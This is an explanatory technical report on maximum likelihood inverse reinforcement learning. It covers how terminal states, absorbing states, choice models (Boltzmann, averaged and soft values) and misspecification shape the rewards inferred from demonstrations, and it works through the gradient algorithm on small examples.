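# Maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of terminal states

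## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of what the agent is trying to achieve, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL) is an IRL method that starts with a candidate reward function, computes how an agent with that reward would probably act, and adjusts the reward to make the recorded actions more probable. Engineers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flying and to predict the routes of taxis (Arora and Doshi, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021). The inferred reward can depend heavily on what the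 algorithm assumes about the time after an episode ends, when there are no more choices to record.

### States, rewards and values

Most work on IRL uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of driving, where the state might include the car's speed, its lane and the positions of nearby cars. Steering left always puts the car in the left lane on a dry, empty road, but on a slippery road there is a small chance that the car goes straight on. "Markov" means that the state has to contain everything that affects what happens next.

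The reward r(s, a) is a number, positive or negative, that the agent receives for taking action a in state s. Some authors attach it to the state alone. Since rewards arrive one after another, the model needs a rule for adding them up, and the usual one is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

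A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may put all the probability on a single action. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions chosen in them. An observer with demonstrations sees samples of the agent's policy but not its reward.

Two further quantities connect rewards to choices. The value V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and acting as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation ties them together:

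Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over the next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the actions a

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid maze with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Each move has a reward of −1. Reaching the top-right corner adds 50, reaching the bottom-left corner adds 20, and either ends the episode. From a cell next to the top-right corner, the best move has a value of −1 + 50 = 49. With no time limit, the best move from one cell further back has a value of −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.51, and the same calculation gives the values for cells further away.

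The equation defines V in terms of itself. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one can solve it by putting any initial guess at V into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution, though slowly when γ is near 1. An IRL algorithm must do this kind of calculation many times because each new guess at the reward creates a new planning problem.

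### How an episode ends

Four notions are easy to run together here: terminal state, absorbing state, goal and time limit.

A terminal state is a state in which the episode ends, so that no further action follows. In another problem from Pardo and colleagues' paper, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of moving the car forward and a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision. The episode ends when the car collides or reaches the exit, and reaching the exit gives a reward of 1. Both outcomes are therefore terminal, but only the exit is a goal, meaning a state that the reward makes worth reaching. The distinction matters for IRL because the observer normally knows the rules of the environment, which determine the terminal states, but is still trying to find out the reward, which determines the goals. A goal also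 need not be terminal. For example, a person who wants to be at home goes on making choices after getting there.

An absorbing state leads only to itself, whatever the agent does. Its main use is notational. The return is an infinite sum for an endless task and a finite sum for an episode. In lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado uses one formula for both by adding an absorbing state that the agent enters when an episode ends. Pardo and colleagues state the usual convention that the absorbing state generates zero reward. This report calls the reward per step in that state the after-end reward, u, so the convention is u = 0.

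The reward in an absorbing state need not be zero. The same paper has a toy problem in which an agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or jump, for a reward of 1, into a trap that it can never leave and that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The trap is absorbing but not terminal, because the negative rewards continue. With no time limit and γ = 0.9, the jump is worth 1 − 9 = −8. If the trap's reward were 0, the jump would be worth 1, so the agent's decision depends entirely on the reward inside the absorbing state.

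A time limit stops the episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Sometimes the limit is part of the task. In the trap problem with a clock, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, and an agent can follow it only if the state includes the remaining time. In the maze, Pardo and colleagues stop each episode after three steps, and an agent too far from both corners does best to stand still. An observer who did not know about the clock could easily conclude that the agent does not care about the 50 points.

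At other times the experimenter sets a limit only to restart the agent from a fresh position. The record stops although the agent's situation continues, which is called truncation. Treating truncation as a real ending changes the problem. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper under a limit of 300 steps that counted as part of the task, and it learned to fling itself forward at the end and fall. When they instead included the estimated future value of the last state in each training episode, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, even from training episodes of only 200. Standard test problems include both kinds of ending. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the simulated runner HalfCheetah stops only at a time limit, while Hopper, Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid also have a natural terminal condition. The paper adds that researchers often overlook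 how these endings are handled or leave it undocumented.

### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In their formulation, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, sees optimal behaviour as either a complete policy or demonstrations, and must infer the reward function. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a given control law optimises. Economists have estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that this field and IRL arrived at much the same equations.

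According to Arora and Doshi, Russell favoured inferring a reward over copying behaviour because a reward transfers better. A small change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward still specifies what the agent should aim for. Economists rely on the same property. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. There were hardly any past examples of a lower tax to extrapolate from, so the economists estimated what car owners want from their behaviour under the high tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Ng and Russell intended inverse reinforcement learning to be used for modelling human and animal learning and for building agents that behave well in a particular domain.

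The second use attracted people concerned with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users or designers intend. Rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. A designer could give it +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead and −1 whenever it does the opposite, but this rule leaves out the distance to the cars ahead and behind, so an agent trained on it would have no incentive to keep a safe distance from either. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that reinforcement learning agents are indifferent to whatever the designer forgot to put into the reward, and that the list of things not to do is much longer than the list of things to do. If an algorithm could infer the reward from the behaviour of competent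 people, the designer would not have to remember everything that belongs in it.

Supporters of this hope recognised its limits early. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which counts IRL as one way of learning a reward, objects that the method assumes people act directly to get what they want, even when that is an inefficient way to communicate it. Someone who wants a robot to bring coffee at eight every morning would rather say so than make coffee at eight several days in a row. The paper's more basic objection concerns how the problem is defined.

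If every reward is zero, both before and after the end of the episode, then every return is zero and so is Q(s, a) for every action in every state. No action is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrator's. If the problem is to find a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, the zero reward is therefore always a solution, but it does not explain the behaviour. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this difficulty. Excluding the zero reward would not make the solution unique, because many other, more informative rewards may also fit the behaviour.

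Vroman gives a slightly more general example, a reward with the same value c in every state. This reward is neutral between policies only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. With γ = 0.9 and the usual u = 0, an agent that receives 1 per step collects 10 if the episode continues forever and 1 if it ends after the first step, so the agent should avoid ending the episode. If it receives −1 per step, it should end the episode as soon as it can.

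Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and may not clearly beat the alternatives under any reward. Assuming optimality also works poorly when the demonstrator is inconsistent. If a person takes two different actions in the same state at different times, both can be optimal only if they are exactly equal in value, so the observer learns nothing from the person choosing one four times as often as the other.

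### Likelihood, and a room with a door

MLIRL scores each candidate reward by how probable the recorded choices are under it, and does not require those choices to be optimal. Suppose a bent coin comes up heads in 8 of 10 tosses, and let p be its unknown chance of heads. The likelihood of a value of p is the probability that a coin with that p would produce this exact sequence, p⁸(1 − p)², which is about 0.001 for p = 0.5 and 0.0067 for p = 0.8. Gradient ascent searches for the best p by starting at some value, say 0.5, and repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that increases the logarithm of the likelihood. The slope of that logarithm is 8/p − 2/(1 − p), which is +12 at p = 0.5, so p increases, and zero at p = 0.8, where the ascent stops.

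MLIRL estimates a set of numbers θ that define the reward function, such as one weight for each feature of the state. The likelihood of θ is the product, over all recorded steps, of the probability that an agent with that reward would take the recorded action. If the observer already knows the transition probabilities, they do not depend on θ and can be left out. The method needs a choice model to turn a reward into action probabilities, usually the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Computing the likelihood for a given θ therefore requires solving a planning problem, and Vroman uses gradient ascent because no direct formula for the best θ is practical.

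The zero reward also loses its special status. In Vroman's version of the model, an agent that gains nothing from any action chooses at random. With two actions, the zero reward therefore fits no better than p = 0.5 does for the bent coin, and it fits badly whenever the demonstrator shows a clear preference.

A small decision problem shows what happens at the end of an episode. An agent is in a room with one door. At each step it can stay, for a reward w, and choose again at the next step, or it can leave, for a reward g, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the rationality parameter β, which measures how sharply the agent favours better actions, is 1. Over a number of episodes an observer records ten choices, and in eight of them the agent leaves. For example, it might have left at once in six episodes and stayed for one step before leaving in two more.

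The problem occurs in real studies. Rawat and Rust describe one by Lee and colleagues, in which readers of serial fiction decide after each instalment whether to read on or exit. Lee and colleagues set both the reward for exiting and the value of the absorbing state that follows to zero, and infer the appeal of reading on relative to those two zeros. In the room with the door, the observer knows everything except w and g. The door leads to an absorbing state whose after-end reward, u, is zero by the usual convention.

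## From a reward to the probability of a choice

To work out the likelihood of the ten choices in the room with the door, an observer needs a choice model that turns w and g into a probability of leaving. In the Boltzmann model, an agent in state s picks action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), with the sum running over all the actions a′ available in s

The probabilities depend only on the differences between action values. With two actions and β = 1, an action worth 1 more than the alternative has a probability of 0.73, and an action worth 2 more has a probability of 0.88. If β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and if β is very large, the agent almost always takes the best one. Every action has a nonzero probability, so a single mistake by the demonstrator cannot rule out a reward.

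Vroman gives two reasons for using this model. It ties the variability of behaviour to the values of the actions, so that worse mistakes are rarer, and its use as a model of human decisions goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The model also makes the likelihood a smooth function of the reward, as gradient ascent requires.

### What the agent expects of its later choices

The formula allows more than one definition of Q. The value of an action includes the value of the next state, which depends on what the agent will do there, and an agent that chooses noisily now may or may not expect to do so later. Three assumptions about this are common, and the same reward can lead to very different behaviour depending on which one is used.

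**Optimal values.** *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) infers a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. Its choice model puts the optimal action values into the Boltzmann formula. The agent therefore chooses noisily at every step, but plans as if all its later choices will be optimal.

**Averaged values.** In 2011 Babeş-Vroman and colleagues published the MLIRL algorithm that Vroman's dissertation develops further ("the 2011 algorithm" from here on). It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average under the agent's own policy:

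V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

This agent takes its future mistakes into account. Vroman sets β to 0.75. She leaves open whether repeated substitution always converges for this equation with an infinite horizon, but reports that it worked well in her finite-horizon experiments.

**Soft values.** Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced in 2010, uses a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum:

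V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

The soft value is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest, and noticeably above it when several actions are about equally good. For two actions with Q = 0 and β = 1, the soft value is log 2, or about 0.69. The extra 0.69 is the entropy of the choice, −Σ π log π, which measures how random it is. An agent with soft values acts as if it receives a bonus for randomising, on top of its reward.

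Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show where the bonus comes from. Suppose the observer describes behaviour by features, such as the number of steps an agent spends in mud, and looks for a policy whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. Usually many policies match, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, because this minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all policies consistent with the data. The solution is a Boltzmann policy with soft values, in which the multipliers that enforce the match serve as reward weights. Repeated substitution converges to a unique set of soft values whenever γ is below 1.

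In the room with the door, let β = 1 and w = g = 0, so that nothing the agent does earns or costs anything. Leaving is worth 0, because the absorbing state gives no reward and offers no further choice. Staying is worth 0.9V, where V is the soft value of the room. Therefore

V = log(exp(0.9V) + exp(0))

Starting from V = 0, repeated substitution gives 0.69, 1.05, 1.28 and eventually about 1.80. The probability of leaving is exp(0)/exp(1.80), or about 0.165. The agent stays about five times in six, even though it has no reward to gain or lose, because each further choice adds entropy and going through the door ends the choices.

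With optimal or averaged values, the same agent leaves half the time. The table also gives the probabilities for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for leaving and 0 for staying.

| Choice model (β = 1, γ = 0.9) | Door probability, w = 0 and g = 0 | Door probability, w = 0 and g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Averaged values | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Soft values | 0.165 | 0.22 |

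In the right-hand column the best plan is to leave at once, but waiting one step lowers the return by only 0.1, so even with optimal values the agent leaves only slightly more than half the time. With averaged values the probability of leaving is slightly higher, because an agent that expects to delay again has less to gain from staying. With soft values the agent still stays 78 per cent of the time.

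These differences affect the inference. With zero reward, the record of eight exits in ten choices has a probability of about 0.001 under the first two models and roughly 2,500 times less under the third.

### Single choices or whole trajectories

Before maximum causal entropy there was a simpler model. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to complete sequences of decisions instead of to single actions. In an environment without chance, a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has probability

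P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely.

This was meant to avoid label bias, a term from the automatic labelling of text. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a road that goes straight to the destination, or right onto a road that forks into two routes to the same place. All three routes are equally good, and there is no discounting. With optimal or averaged values, the driver takes the left-hand route half the time and each right-hand route a quarter of the time, only because the left-hand route has fewer forks.

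The bias can even make a worse route more likely than the best one. Suppose one of the two right-hand routes is worth 0.2, and the other right-hand route and the left-hand route are worth 0. A driver with optimal values and β = 1 takes the best route about 30 per cent of the time and the left-hand route 45 per cent of the time. In the trajectory model, the best route has a probability of 38 per cent and the others 31 per cent each.

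Soft values also remove the bias. When the three routes are equally good, the second fork has a soft value of log 2, so turning right is exp(log 2) = 2 times as likely as turning left, and each route gets a third. Gleave and Toyer prove more generally that the trajectory model is the special case of maximum causal entropy for deterministic environments. Under soft values, the log-probability of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the present one. Without chance or discounting, the intermediate values cancel in the sum along a trajectory, so the trajectory's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant, as in the trajectory model.

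Label bias may not always be a fault. A driver who decides at each junction, without thinking about how many routes lie beyond it, would produce the same uneven split. The trajectory model also has a weakness, since recording one road as two parallel lanes on the map makes that road more likely. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto report a comparison on real driving routes, using 22 features of the roads. The trajectory model scored 78.79 per cent on route matching and the model based on Ramachandran and Amir's scored 77.30 per cent, with log probabilities of −6.85 and −7.91 respectively. This favours the trajectory model, though the gain in matching is small.

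The trajectory model fails more seriously when the environment involves chance. The obvious extension is to multiply exp(R) by the probabilities of the transitions. Gleave and Toyer test this on an example they adapt from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5, so a sensible agent avoids it.

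Without discounting, the weights are e for the safe path, e/2 for a lucky shortcut and practically zero for an unlucky one. After dividing by their sum, the agent takes the safe path two times in three and succeeds with the shortcut one time in three. No policy could produce this, because the shortcut fails half the time. The formula in effect lets the agent choose to be lucky by giving up log 2 in reward, and the penalty of −100 hardly affects the prediction. Under maximum causal entropy, the agent has to choose before it knows the outcome, which is the restriction "causal" refers to, and the probability of taking the shortcut is practically zero. The entropy bonus covers the randomness of the agent's actions, given what it knows at the time, but not the randomness of the environment.

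### Hidden reasons instead of mistakes

Economists reached the same formula without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. In John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the decision-maker always takes the best action, but the analyst cannot see everything that makes it best. The Indian Institute of Science lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrate this with a traveller who chooses a mode of transport based on cost, time, reliability and safety. The analyst has data only on cost and time, and treats the rest as a random shock.

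Let Q(a) be the part of an action's value that the analyst can compute, and let the full value be Q(a) + ε(a). The shocks ε(a) are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The chance that every action's full value is below x is the product of such terms:

exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^(Q(a)))

This is again a Gumbel distribution, moved to the right by log Σ exp(Q(a)). The value of the best action is therefore the log-sum-exp on average, plus the mean of a Gumbel shock. The chance that a particular action a is the best and has a full value close to x is proportional to

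e^(Q(a)) × e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^(Q(a′)))

Only the first factor depends on the action. So for every x, each action's probability of being best is proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Scaling the shocks by 1/β gives the formula for any other β. Under this interpretation, β measures how much the analyst can see of what matters to the agent.

The two readings lead to different views of the soft value. If the shocks are real advantages to the agent, then having more options makes it better off, and log-sum-exp is the correct value of a state. If the noise consists of mistakes, the agent gains nothing from the noise, and the averaged values of the 2011 algorithm are the better description. Choice frequencies in a single state cannot show which reading is right.

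The mean of a Gumbel shock is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and the slides include it in the value of each state. If the agent keeps choosing forever, the constant doesn't change the choice probabilities, because it raises every state's value by the same amount. In the room with the door it does change them, because the agent receives new shocks only while it stays. With w = g = 0, adding 0.577 to the equation raises the value of the room from 1.80 to about 5.82 and lowers the door probability from 0.165 to 0.005. Shifting the shocks so that their mean is zero removes the constant and gives the soft value exactly.

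### The scale of the reward

Suppose the observer multiplies all rewards by 10, including any after-end reward, and divides β by 10. In each of the three versions every action value becomes ten times as large, so βQ stays the same and so does every choice probability. No amount of data can separate β from the scale of the reward. In the room with the door, eight exits in ten choices imply at best fit that

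β × (Q(leave) − Q(stay)) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

so leaving is worth 1.39 more than staying if β = 1 and 13.9 more if β = 0.1. A careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one leave the same record.

The usual solution is to fix β in advance, much as economists fix the spread of the shocks. The scale of the reward then has a definite meaning, because doubling the reward makes the behaviour less random. Under the older assumption of perfect choice, by contrast, multiplying the reward by any positive number never changes the best policy, as Gleave and Toyer note. Even with β fixed, the scale depends on the value chosen. We therefore cannot conclude from two separately fitted rewards that one person cares about something twice as much as another, unless we have independent reason to think they are equally careful.

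### Do people choose this way?

The Boltzmann model allows only random mistakes, which are less likely the more reward they forgo. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that people also make systematic mistakes. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every deviation as noise may predict this person's behaviour very well and still represent the person as wanting to smoke.

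Their alternative keeps the Boltzmann formula and adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd for a constant k. A person who discounts this way prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, and so makes plans they later abandon. In one of the paper's examples, an agent heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A more self-aware agent takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

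Evans and colleagues then gave their algorithm three episodes in which the same agent ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour. The algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the agent preferred the café.

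This is good evidence that the choice model can reverse the inferred preference. It is weaker evidence that the richer model is correct, because the human judges were almost evenly divided. The experiment also compared the algorithm's inferences with the judges' guesses, not with anyone's actual preferences. Evans and colleagues list a better standard of comparison as a priority.

One might hope to learn the demonstrator's biases and reward together from enough behaviour, with a preference for simple explanations to settle any ties. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this cannot work in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into actions. Many pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same policy. For the person who leaves the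 room eight times in ten, there are at least these:

- a Boltzmann planner with a reward that favours leaving;
- a planner that makes worse actions more likely, with the same reward multiplied by −1;
- a planner that ignores rewards and leaves 80 per cent of the time, with a reward of zero.

All three pairs fit the behavior perfectly, but they imply completely different things about what the person wants. Favoring the simplest pair does not help, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description and the last pair needs no reward at all. A realistic account of human psychology is likely to be more complicated than any of them.

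The argument applies to inference from behaviour and simplicity alone, so the natural reply is to add other assumptions or evidence. Evans and colleagues consider only a few kinds of planner, all of which try to get what they want. Another option is to use evidence besides the choices, such as the smoker's statement that they wish to quit. I think both replies are reasonable, but neither refutes the argument, because both assume something about how people's wants relate to what they do or say that can't be confirmed from the record of choices.

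Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how much harm results when an algorithm assumes one link between reward and behaviour but the demonstrator follows another. They call the algorithm robust to this error if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, on a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order. They find that the assumption of perfect choice is fragile, the Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate errors, and maximum causal entropy lies in between. The underlying paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), makes the stronger claim that the assumption of perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification.

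When the Boltzmann model uses optimal values, its advantage comes from always giving the highest probability to the action with the highest value. The observer therefore infers that whatever the demonstrator does most often is best. If the demonstrator's most frequent action is in fact the best one, unlike the smoker's, the inferred reward has the right optimal policy even when the exact probabilities are wrong.

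Soft values lack this protection. Suppose that w = 0 and g = −0.1, so the agent slightly dislikes leaving, and that it chooses by optimal values with β = 1. It leaves 47.5 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that w = 0 but assumes soft values thinks the agent gives up an entropy bonus when it leaves, and so explains the frequent leaving by a large reward, with g about +5.7. This estimate has the wrong sign and implies that the best policy is to leave at once, when it is actually to stay for ever.

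Skalse and Abate also find that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities. The first is a problem because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. These results assume unlimited data and show only whether a model is robust. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning to misspecification*, measures the size of the error and concludes that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

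Attitudes to risk are a further source of misspecification, because all the models above assume that the agent cares only about its expected return. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a choice between a certain 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. Many people would gamble if they had already earned 1,000 euros but take the certain 50 if they had earned nothing. Their choice depends on past rewards, whereas a policy in the usual sense depends only on the current state.

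Lazzati and Metelli therefore model the agent as maximising the expected value of U(G), where G is the total return and U is a utility function representing the agent's attitude to risk. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line and risk-averse if U flattens out as G grows. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small five-step problem with monetary rewards, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had earned so far. The sample is small and the participants only described their choices, but the result counts against every model in which choices depend only on the current state.

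Adding past earnings to the state would fix the older models in principle, but the number of states could then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The new model has limits too. Lazzati and Metelli infer U while taking the reward as known, and prove that behaviour in a single environment may still fit several utility functions that lead to different choices in other environments. Observing the same person in several environments can rule out some of these functions.

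## The loop of guessing, solving and adjusting

There are too many possible reward functions to try them all, so MLIRL starts with a single guess and improves it in a loop. *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate, Subramanian and Littman, 2011) presents the algorithm, and Vroman's dissertation gives the details.

### The 2011 algorithm, line by line

The algorithm needs the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, a set of demonstrations, and a list of features φ₁, φ₂, … that describe each state and action in numbers. The user also sets the number of rounds and a step size α for each round. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

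r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

so finding the reward means finding the weights θ. The steps are:

1. Choose starting weights at random.
2. Compute the reward for these weights, and find the action values Q by value iteration, which is the repeated substitution described earlier, using averaged values.
3. Turn Q into a policy π with the Boltzmann formula.
4. Add up log π(a | s) over every recorded state and action. The sum is the log-likelihood L.
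5. Compute the gradient of L, which shows how fast L changes with each weight, and add α times the gradient to the weights.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new weights. After the last round, return the weights.

Vroman illustrates the result with a five-by-five grid in which some cells contain puddles. The algorithm gets a single demonstration, in which the agent takes a shortest path from a start cell to a goal cell that avoids the puddles. The three features are ordinary ground, puddle and goal. The learned reward is highest for the goal, since otherwise the agent would probably have gone somewhere else, and lower for puddles than for ground. A reward for the goal alone would explain why the agent took a shortest path, but not why it chose this one over the shortest paths that go through puddles. A penalty for puddles makes the demonstrated path more probable. Under the learned reward, the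 probability of the whole path is 0.1662.

The features also let the algorithm estimate rewards for places the demonstrator never visited. Lopes and colleagues used a similar gradient in 2009, but with a separate reward for every state, and Vroman points out that their estimates are inaccurate for states missing from the demonstrations. If one weight applies to all puddles, one avoided puddle is evidence about all of them, but the observer has to know in advance which features matter.

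The observer must also choose how many rounds to run. Vroman tried several numbers in her main experiment and kept the one that gave the best results. She could do this because she had written the true reward herself. An observer who does not know the reward can only watch the likelihood and stop when it no longer rises much.

### Carrying derivatives through value iteration

Step 5 is hard because a weight affects the recorded choice through the immediate reward, the rewards in all later states, and the agent's later choices. No simple formula covers all three effects, so the algorithm computes the derivatives alongside the values.

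Let ∂ stand for the derivative with respect to one weight, θⱼ. Each sweep of value iteration, meaning one pass over all the states, first updates the action values and their derivatives:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

∂Q(s, a) = φⱼ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′)

It then updates the policy with the Boltzmann formula. Vroman writes the derivative of the policy as a long quotient, which simplifies to

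∂π(a | s) = β π(a | s) [∂Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)]

Finally the sweep updates the state values:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

∂V(s) = Σ [π(a | s) ∂Q(s, a) + Q(s, a) ∂π(a | s)]

The next sweep uses the new V and ∂V. After the last sweep, the derivative of the log-likelihood is a sum over the recorded steps:

∂L = β Σ [∂Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)]

The bracketed term compares the recorded action with the average action in the same state. If the recorded action leads, now or later, to more of feature j than the average action does, the algorithm raises the weight of that feature.

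In the room with the door, let g = 0 and let the observer estimate only w, starting from w = 0. With averaged values, both actions are then worth 0 and each has a probability of 0.5. In the first sweep, ∂Q for staying is 1, because one more unit of w adds one unit to the reward for staying once. In the second sweep it is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, because the agent may stay again. The third sweep gives 1.65, and the limit is 1.82. The derivative for leaving is 0 throughout. With only one state and two actions, the average gradient per recorded choice is

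(recorded share of stays − predicted share of stays) × ∂Q(stay) = (0.2 − 0.5) × 1.82 ≈ −0.55

so the algorithm lowers w.

The method needs one derivative for every combination of state, action and weight. Vroman's main experiment uses a grid of 256 cells with four actions and 16 features, so each sweep computes 1,024 action values and 16,384 derivatives. A computer can handle this easily, but the numbers grow quickly with the size of the problem.

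### A simpler gradient for soft values

With soft values, the derivative of the policy is not needed. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities, so

∂V(s) = Σ π(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)

Substituting the expression for ∂Q gives the usual equation for an expected discounted total, so ∂V(s) is the discounted amount of feature j that an agent following π is expected to collect from state s onwards.

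The log-likelihood simplifies too. Let β = 1. The log-probability of a choice is Q(s, a) − V(s), so for the choice at step t

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ)

where E is the average over the possible next states. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, multiply the log-probability at step t by γᵗ before adding up. The value of each later state then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and on average the two cancel. Only the value of the first state remains:

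L = (average discounted reward in the demonstrations) − (average V(s₀))

Since the derivative of V is an expected feature total, the gradient for a linear reward is

∂L = (discounted total of feature j in the demonstrations) − (discounted total expected under the current policy)

If the demonstrator steps in fewer puddles than the current policy would, the weight for puddles goes down. When all the totals match, the gradient is zero and the search ends. Maximum causal entropy IRL starts from this same matching condition, and Zeng and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution for linear rewards.

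In the room with the door, the relevant feature is staying. Suppose the ten choices came from eight episodes, six in which the agent left at once and two in which it stayed for one step first. The average discounted number of stays is then 2/8 = 0.25. With w = g = 0 and soft values, an agent stays with probability 0.835 each time, and its expected discounted number of stays is 0.835/(1 − 0.9 × 0.835), or about 3.36. The gradient is 0.25 − 3.36 = −3.11 per episode.

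Discounting the likelihood slightly changes the objective, because later choices in an episode count for less even though they are equally good evidence. In the example, the two late exits count for 0.9 each, and the best-fitting w is about −1.566, compared with about −1.587 when all ten choices count equally. The gap is small because the episodes are short. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) writes the likelihood without discounting but uses discounted feature totals for its gradient, and the two agree exactly only when γ = 1. Its version of the loop is otherwise the shortest statement of the method: solve for the policy with soft values, receive a small batch of demonstrations, and add to the weights a multiple of the difference in feature totals.

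The cancellation also depends on averaging over many demonstrations. In a finite record, the next state that occurred may differ from the expected one, so some terms are left over. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, drop these terms. They argue that the result is closer to the log-likelihood of an unlimited record than the ordinary likelihood is, and they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

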